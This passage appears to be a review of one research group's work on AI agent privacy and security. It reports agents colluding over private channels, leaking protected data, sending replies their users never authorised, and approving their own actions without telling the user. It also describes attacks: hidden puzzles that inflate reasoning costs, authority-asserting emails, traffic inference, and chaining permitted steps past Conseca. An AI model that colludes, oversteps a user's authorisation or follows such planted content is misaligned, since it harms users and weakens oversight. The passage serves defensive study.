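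Shvartzshnaider and Duddu also criticised researchers for not checking whether a model's judgement changes when the question is reworded. Yi, Suciu and colleagues, including Bagdasarian, cited this criticism in *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts* (2025) and measured the effect of rewording. This answers part of the objection, but the study took most of its cases from PrivacyLens and ConfAIde, two benchmarks that Shvartzshnaider and Duddu had faulted for their treatment of norms.

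### Missing context

Both benchmarks contained only cases in which sharing would be wrong, so a model could score perfectly by always refusing. Yi and colleagues added a matching case in which sharing would be appropriate for each one, which gave them 986 cases based on PrivacyLens and 540 based on ConfAIde. They measured precision, the share of a model's approvals that were correct, and recall, the share of appropriate cases that it approved.

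Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were all too cautious. On the PrivacyLens cases, their precision was between 85.6% and 92.2%, but their recall was only 62.7% to 75.7%. Small changes in the prompt's wording had large effects. When the researchers asked Claude to consider privacy norms, its recall on the ConfAIde cases fell from 75.2% to 33.0%, while its precision rose by one point. Asking models to share as much as possible while respecting privacy raised recall in only two of six comparisons.

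The researchers blamed much of this on missing context. In one case, an insurance agent wants to send a client's insurance information to a coworker on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The benchmark labels this "inappropriate", but Gemini approved the message, assuming that the company had standard security rules. Yi and colleagues point out that the coworker might be covering for the agent during a holiday or might be a friend who wants to gossip. The benchmark records the same five parameters for both situations, so a model cannot use them to tell which one applies.

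They next used a framework called Camber to test which extra details would help. Neutral details made little difference, and some made the results worse. Details relevant to the decision, such as whether the client had consented, helped much more. For Gemini on the PrivacyLens cases, relevant details about the transmission principle raised precision from 86.5% to 99.8% and recall from 69.0% to 88.8%. The largest gains in the study were 13.3 percentage points in precision and 22.3 in recall.

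These gains are probably close to the most an agent could achieve, because the model that wrote the relevant details was given the correct answer and told to make the case clearer in that direction. A real agent would have to work out what to ask, and its user would have to reply accurately. The study also found that a model's explanation was a poor guide to what information it needed. Clarifying an assumption Gemini had mentioned helped no more than clarifying one it hadn't.

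### How much current agents leak

By October 2026, researchers were testing agents that searched mailboxes, documents and calendars for themselves. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 12 agents on 936 tasks in the AgentCIScope benchmark. Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, disclosed protected information in the fewest tasks (32.5%), and Gemini 3.8 Flash, running in Google's agent framework, did so in the most (94.4%). In one task, a recruiter asked an agent based on GPT-6 Astra to send a manager an update on a job candidate, and the agent included a sensitive background-check record.

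The agents were much better at protecting data that looks sensitive in any context. On average, they leaked credit-card information 17.1% of the time and booking details 76.5% of the time. Contextual integrity predicts this kind of error in a system that has learned a list of secrets but not when ordinary facts are private.

No outsider attacked the agents in these tests, so the figures aren't comparable with the AirGapAgent results. They also overstate leakage in everyday use, because Guo and colleagues worded the tasks to encourage oversharing, for instance by asking for a message that would make sense on its own. But the instructions never asked for protected information, and an agent could complete each task without it.

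*AgentPrivArena* tested mostly older models on 389 tasks and found leaks in 33.4% of them for GPT-5.4 and 58.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with an average of 46.8% across five models. A general instruction to respect privacy lowered the average only to 43.0%. Having a second model inspect each outgoing message and block or generalise private details reduced leakage to 17.8% when that model applied contextual integrity and 19.7% when it applied data minimisation, and the agents remained about as helpful. The small gap suggests that AirGapAgent loses little by relying on minimisation in ordinary office tasks. The result can't settle the dispute over contextual integrity, because the tasks and the lists of protected facts came from PrivacyLens.

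These benchmarks also show a practical difficulty for AirGapAgent, which assumed that a user's data came as a list of labelled items. In a real mailbox, one email may contain both the date an agent needs and a diagnosis it should keep private, so a minimiser would have to edit documents as well as select them.

### Conseca

An agent can do harm without disclosing anything, for example by deleting files. In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) extended the separation of trusted from untrusted information to everything an agent does through its tools. Their system, Conseca, relies on a policy, which is a set of rules for which actions the agent may take in a given task. UMass Amherst says Google Cloud has adopted this design.

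When the user makes a request, a language model writes a policy for that request alone. The model receives the request, the documentation for the agent's tools and any context that the developer has marked as trusted, but not the contents of emails or files. The agent's planner, usually another language model, then proposes one action at a time. Ordinary code compares each action with the policy and either runs it or returns the reason for refusing. The planner does read emails and files, so a prompt injection in them may change what it proposes, but it can't change how the code checks the proposal.

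In the paper's example, a user, Alice, asks the agent to find unread work emails and respond to any urgent ones. The trusted context consists of usernames and email addresses. The model writes a policy under which the agent may send an email only if the sender is Alice, the recipient's address ends in "@work.com" and the subject contains "urgent". The agent may not delete any emails, because the task doesn't require it. Each rule comes with a short explanation that a person can check. The policy would stop the agent from sending Alice's mail to a stranger's address. But it doesn't restrict the body of a message, so the agent could still tell a colleague something confidential.

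Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 computer tasks involving files and email, using Gemini 1.5 Pro. Averaged over five trials, the agent completed 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.0 with Conseca, and 12.2 with a fixed permissive policy that banned only deletion. Unlike Conseca, the permissive policy did not block inappropriate actions. The agent completed no tasks under a fixed restrictive policy that banned every change to files or mail, because every task required some change.

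The evidence on security is more limited because the researchers tested a single, unsophisticated attack. They planted an email asking the recipient to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to an employee's address. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort emails into categories. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to carry out the requests in urgent emails. The researchers call their results preliminary.

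They also acknowledge two fundamental limitations. A policy can only be as good as the model's understanding of the user's preferences, social norms and the steps a task requires. Because the model receives only trusted context, it also can't predict actions that depend on untrusted content. For example, if a user asks an agent to do whatever a manager's email requests, the model has to write the policy without reading the email.

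Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) point out in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* that because Conseca checks actions one by one, a planner under an attacker's influence could combine permitted steps into a harmful sequence. Under Alice's policy, for example, it might read a confidential email and then send the contents to another colleague with "urgent" in the subject line. Stricter rules for single actions would make such sequences harder to build, but ruling them out would require checking the whole series.

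Villa and colleagues also object that Conseca uses one language model to protect another, which leaves the defence open to the same kind of attack. This objection is less convincing in general, because the model that writes the policy never reads the emails in which an attacker would normally hide instructions. But it applies if an attacker can get text into the trusted context. The prototype trusted email addresses and file names, and Tsai and Bagdasarian note that an email address is long enough to hold malicious instructions.

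## Research at UMass Amherst and public views on AI agents

AirGapAgent and Conseca limit what an agent discloses and which actions it takes. Much of Bagdasarian's research at UMass concerns harm that can occur even when an agent stays within such limits. A web page can increase the agent's costs, the agent's network traffic can reveal what its user is researching, and the agent can side with some of the agents it works with against the others.

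### OverThink

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Model providers charge for these steps by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word, but users rarely see the steps. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can increase the charge by hiding a laborious puzzle in a page the model will read. The model solves the puzzle and then answers the user's question as usual. Users on a free or flat-rate plan have no reason to notice, and the company running the application pays for the extra tokens.

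In one example, a user asks what year the first human landed on Mars. The attacker has added a Markov decision process, a maths problem about the long-run value of moving between states with different rewards, to the article that the model retrieves. The attacker also instructs the model to include the word "true" in its answer if the result is greater than 7. The model still replied that nobody has landed on Mars, but its reasoning grew from 384 tokens to 10,624.

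Language models can reason longer about puzzles that people find easier. Across three models, a Sudoku took 21,080 reasoning tokens on average, while problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad took 8,923. The researchers suspect that models reason longest when they can check each small step, find a mistake and go back. Once an attacker has a suitable type of puzzle, they can use a language model to write variations on the examples that have produced the longest reasoning so far, then keep whichever variation produces the most.

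The largest reported increase in reasoning tokens is 46-fold, for OpenAI's o1 on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. The multiple is high mainly because o1 normally uses so few reasoning tokens on these questions. Under attack, it used between 7,150 and 7,710 in all five tests. Without the attack, it used 160 on SQuAD and 1,300 on a set of murder mysteries, where the increase was sixfold. On FreshQA, a set of factual questions, o1's usage rose 13-fold, and a puzzle tailored to the surrounding article raised GPT-5's usage 27.7-fold. Accuracy usually changed by only a few points, although Claude 3.7's fell from 80% to 66% on the mysteries.

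Kumar and colleagues conclude that newer models are more vulnerable, but their results are mixed. On FreshQA, both GPT-5 and the older o3-mini normally used about 560 reasoning tokens, but under attack GPT-5 used 3,610 and o3-mini used 2,180. On SQuAD, o3-mini did worse, using 4,900 tokens to GPT-5's 2,940.

The attack also worked on coding agents, which read files that other people have written. The puzzle was most effective in a skill file, which gives an agent instructions for a type of task. Placing it there raised reasoning 12.7-fold in OpenCode, 4.3-fold in Codex and 2.8-fold in Claude Code, and the resulting programs still passed all their tests. The paper's abstract gives a 17-fold increase for coding agents, but the highest average in its results is 12.7-fold. In one run, when a user asked OpenCode for a blackjack game, its reasoning grew 45-fold, from 215 tokens to 9,693.

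Three commercial and open-source detectors for malicious prompts failed to flag the puzzles, which contain nothing forbidden. Having another model rewrite the retrieved text worked better. It eliminated the extra reasoning caused by a generic puzzle but lowered accuracy from 60% to 50%. When the attacker had tailored the puzzle to the article's subject, rewriting still left a 1.5-fold increase in reasoning, and accuracy fell to 40%. The paper calls the defences it tested largely ineffective, which is too harsh on rewriting as a protection against the low-effort, generic attack.

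### What a research agent's traffic reveals

Some people and organisations run research agents on their own machines so that no AI company sees their questions. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues showed in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (2025) that an internet provider or the operator of an office firewall may still be able to work out much of what they asked. The paper appeared at USENIX Security in 2026.

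Encryption hides the contents of web pages, but an observer on the network can often see which sites are visited, in what order and when, and how much data is exchanged. An agent leaves an unusually detailed record because it visits between 70 and 140 sites to answer a single question. An agent researching reproductive health, for example, might contact clinics, support forums and medical sites within a few minutes.

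To carry out the attack, the observer first runs a similar agent on invented or public questions and records which sites each question leads to. The observer then gives a language model five of these question-and-record pairs, along with the record of a real user's agent, and asks it to guess the user's question.

Jeong and colleagues scored the guesses from 0 to 1 on four measures. In the main test, guesses averaged 0.77 for the type of task and 0.735 for the type of source, such as a health database. The paper's claim that the attack recovers "over 73%" of this knowledge refers to these two scores, not to the share of questions the observer reconstructed. Guesses scored 0.52 for the specific subject, which is a better guide to how much of a secret has leaked. Each test used only 20 questions, and scores were lower for two other agents, AutoGen and Browser-Use.

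An observer who watches several browsing sessions can also build a profile of the user. From seven sessions, the attack inferred up to 19 of 32 personal traits, such as age or political ideology. The test users were invented, and a language model wrote their questions to reflect selected traits, so real users may be harder to profile.

The observer in this study could read site names because the users had no VPN, Tor or encrypted web address look-ups. A VPN would hide the names from the internet provider, but the VPN company might see them instead. The researchers tried adding decoy questions and steering agents towards general-purpose sites. These defences reduced the attack's effectiveness by 29% on average, with little loss in the quality of the agents' reports.

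The survey *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes how an outsider who sees only an agent's search queries can infer facts from its user's private documents. A newer benchmark called MosaicLeaks measures this leak. Agents that perform better tend to leak more because they put more context into each query. AirGapAgent can't prevent this leak, because the outsider never asks the agent for anything.

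### Terrarium and Colosseum

The group's third line of work studies how several agents share a task. *Terrarium* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) presents a test environment built around the blackboard, a design from early AI research in which separate programs cooperate by posting to a shared workspace. In a scheduling task, each agent can see only its own user's calendar, so the agents have to post messages to find times that suit everyone. Because all messages go through the blackboards, researchers can read them, alter them or add a hostile agent. Each task also has a numerical score for the whole team, so researchers can measure the damage from an attack.

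Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used this environment in *COLOSSEUM* to look for collusion, in which some of the agents coordinate to pursue a goal of their own at the team's expense. If F is the team's score, x* the agents' choices in normal operation and x their choices when some of them may be colluding, the loss to the team is

F(x*) − F(x)

The researchers call this loss "regret". They also calculate regret for each agent: the gap between its reward and the best it could have earned given what the others chose. They define the "coalition advantage" as the average regret of everyone else minus the average regret of the suspected colluders. If each suspect has a regret of 1 point and each of the others has a regret of 4, the advantage is 3. Separately, a language model reads the messages and rates them for collusion from 0 to 5.

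The main experiment gave two agents a private channel without suggesting that they misuse it, and compared the results with those from the same tasks without the channel. Nakamura and colleagues write in the abstract that most of the 19 models showed a propensity to collude. Eleven had a higher coalition advantage with the channel, but about half would be expected to by chance. The average increase across the models was 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the data are consistent with the channel having no effect on what agents did.

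The messages did change, with their collusion rating rising by 0.51 on average (interval 0.35 to 0.71). But some of this may be ordinary teamwork. In the paper's example of "unprompted" collusion, one agent tells another which poster task it is taking and suggests they avoid duplicating work. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having an extra channel. They later ran more trials with GPT-4.1 mini and found a significant increase in its coalition advantage, but they had picked that model because its first result was high.

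Colosseum offers firmer evidence about agents instructed to collude. In a simulated hospital network, coalitions achieved their aims more reliably when they included the agent that controlled shared supplies. When a monitor read the private channel and reported any deals on the public one, the average coalition advantage fell from 3.8 to 0.4. In another test, hostile agents spread a false claim that someone was unavailable for meetings, and other agents believed it in 8 of 40 cases. No agents believed the claim after the researchers gave every agent a reliable record of that person's calendar.

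These experiments are directly relevant to Bagdasarian and Zilberstein's Schmidt Sciences grant, which is for studying how agents can judge whether to trust one another. The Colosseum paper acknowledges support from the Schmidt Sciences AI Safety Science programme.

The group's other recent work includes a benchmark called PISAs and a CoRL 2026 paper on compromising robot training through world models, which predict how a robot's actions will affect its surroundings.

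### "AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections"

In May 2026, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian considered how a single agent that reads messages from strangers should decide what to trust. Many defences against prompt injection try to separate data from instructions, so that an agent never follows text it was only meant to read. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that this approach misses attacks that contain no suspicious instruction, only a false claim about what the user has allowed. It can also make an agent ignore a true claim.

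They tested this with 4,200 pairs of work emails, each pair almost identical except for one clause. In one pair, a contracts department sends a draft agreement. The version that asserts authority says company rules have "pre-authorized" the recipient's assistant to acknowledge it, while the neutral version says an automated reply would be fine.

The researchers tested whether two detectors from Meta, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, could tell the versions apart. The detectors' AUROC scores were 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a random authority-asserting email as more suspicious than a random neutral one. The detectors look for phrases such as "ignore all instructions", which the researchers had deliberately left out. The detectors also received only the email, which can't show what the user has authorised.

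The next test also gave the model the user's request. Some users asked only for a summary of their emails, so the model should not have replied to anyone. Others asked it to reply. The researchers compared Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign, a version of it that Meta trained to resist prompt injection. The table shows how often each model sent a reply.

| Model | Summary only, neutral email | Summary only, authority-asserting email | Replies authorised, neutral email | Replies authorised, authority-asserting email |
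|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| SecAlign | 85.1% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

SecAlign, the safety-trained model, sent unauthorised replies to 88.2% of the authority-asserting emails, compared with 54.0% for Llama, its base model. Both models already replied to neutral emails far too often, and the false claim of authority added only 3.1 percentage points for SecAlign and 4.2 for Llama. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the models disregard the limits of a user's request, but weaker evidence that a false claim deceives them. It tested only one safety-trained model, so it can't show that such training generally backfires.

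SecAlign was also worse than Llama at reporting suspicious content. Neither model sent the email the attacker wanted when tested on 4,300 conventional injections written by people. But when the researchers asked the models to report suspicious content, Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign only 54.6%. In separate red-teaming, emails tailored to make an action look authorised often succeeded against leading commercial models.

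### Testing the impossibility argument

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian generalize from these results, arguing that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests. For example, an email might ask an agent to process a travel refund and say that the department head has approved it. The agent should process the refund if the approval is real and refuse if the sender made it up, but an attacker can always write the same email an honest sender would.

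A later version of the paper states this as a theorem. Suppose the agent has exactly the same information in both cases and pays the refund with probability p. It then pays the dishonest sender with probability p and refuses the honest one with probability 1 − p:

p + (1 − p) = 1

At least one of these errors must therefore have a probability of one half or more. A more capable model can't avoid this, because it still lacks the information it would need to do better. Conseca has the same problem when a user asks an agent to do whatever a manager's email requests.

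The proof is correct, but it depends on the agent having the same information in both cases. If the agent can look up the approval in the finance department's records, the two cases look different and the theorem no longer applies. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge this and add that they haven't proved that indistinguishable cases exist in every deployment. They expect these cases to become more common as agents gain autonomy, because attackers can invent endless situations and each verification method covers only some of them. The "always" in the title depends on this prediction, which they hedge with "may".

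How much verification helps depends on what it verifies. A cryptographic signature can prove that a colleague sent the refund email, but not that the colleague is telling the truth about the department head. A record of approvals settles that, as the shared calendar record did in Colosseum. But someone has to maintain the record and connect the agent to it, and an honest request has to wait if the approval hasn't been entered. Informal permissions, such as a remark in a corridor, may not be recorded at all.

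The agent could also ask its user. This resolves the ambiguity when the user knows the answer, such as whether they authorised something. It helps less when the user would also have to ask the department head. Frequent questions take away much of the benefit of having an agent. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that most relied heavily on asking the user. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action that its permissions covered, and users could not grant it in advance. Michael and Roesner warn that people who face too many requests tend to approve more than they should.

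Companies can reduce approval requests by letting a language model approve some actions, but that model may face the same ambiguous claims. Michael and Roesner found that Claude's chatbot sometimes approved actions this way without telling the user. With the setting on "Needs approval", it created an email draft without asking and later replied that it had inferred permission from the user's prompt.

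Clearer instructions at the start may be an easier option. In another of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests, a colleague's email asked the agent to do an authorised internal task and also to write to someone outside the organisation, which the user had not approved. GPT-5.2 contacted the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user had said beforehand that external messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two. The agents still completed the internal task nearly every time. But every external message in this test was unauthorised, so the result doesn't show how many useful messages such a rule would delay.

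The theorem also gives the two errors equal weight, though a user usually won't. Wrongly acknowledging receipt of a document does little harm, so an agent could reasonably acknowledge receipt on a stranger's word and ask questions only about payments or confidential files. The argument is therefore a strong objection to agents that take consequential actions on claims they can't check, but a much weaker one to agents that can consult reliable records and ask for confirmation when the stakes are high, provided users accept some delay.

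### The 2025 keynote and the 2026 report

Bagdasarian had made a similar case six months earlier in a keynote at the AI security workshop of CCS 2025, a computer security conference in Taipei. In a Bluesky thread on 6 November, Bagdasarian (2025) summarised the keynote's main idea as moving from asking "can the model do X?" to asking "should it do X here?" He wrote that without policies that depend on context, agents either become less useful or are open to new attacks.

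He already described the underlying problems as "unsolvable in general". He proposed reducing the risk by writing a policy for each situation, then applying it through both the model's own reasoning and software that checks the agent's actions. This proposal is close to Conseca's design, and it suggests that he sees the impossibility argument as a reason to manage the risk rather than give up on agents.

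In the thread, he also listed three questions about agents: whether their output has a spin or bias, which of their inputs they can trust, and what new problems come with complex systems such as research agents. He had studied the first with Shmatikov in 2021, during his doctorate and before he had published anything on agents. For future work, he named user interaction design, better datasets, ways to find out what people consider appropriate, and the question of who is right when agents disagree.

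On 5 October 2026, Bagdasarian and Marco Gruteser announced a report on these issues in Google Research's *Open and Emergent Problems in Agentic Privacy and Security*. They write that agents need to understand context-dependent norms of behaviour and must also be constrained by them. The report grew out of a workshop and sets out open research problems at the system, model and user levels. Including users fits the impossibility argument, since only the user can confirm some claims.

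The report has more than 60 authors, with Bagdasarian first and Gruteser last. They include Nissenbaum, whose theory inspired the report, and Yan Shvartzshnaider, who had criticised AirGapAgent's use of that theory the year before. Tadayoshi Kohno, who co-wrote the 2026 critique of Conseca, and Eleanor Birrell, who worked with Bagdasarian on Ancile during his doctorate, are also authors.
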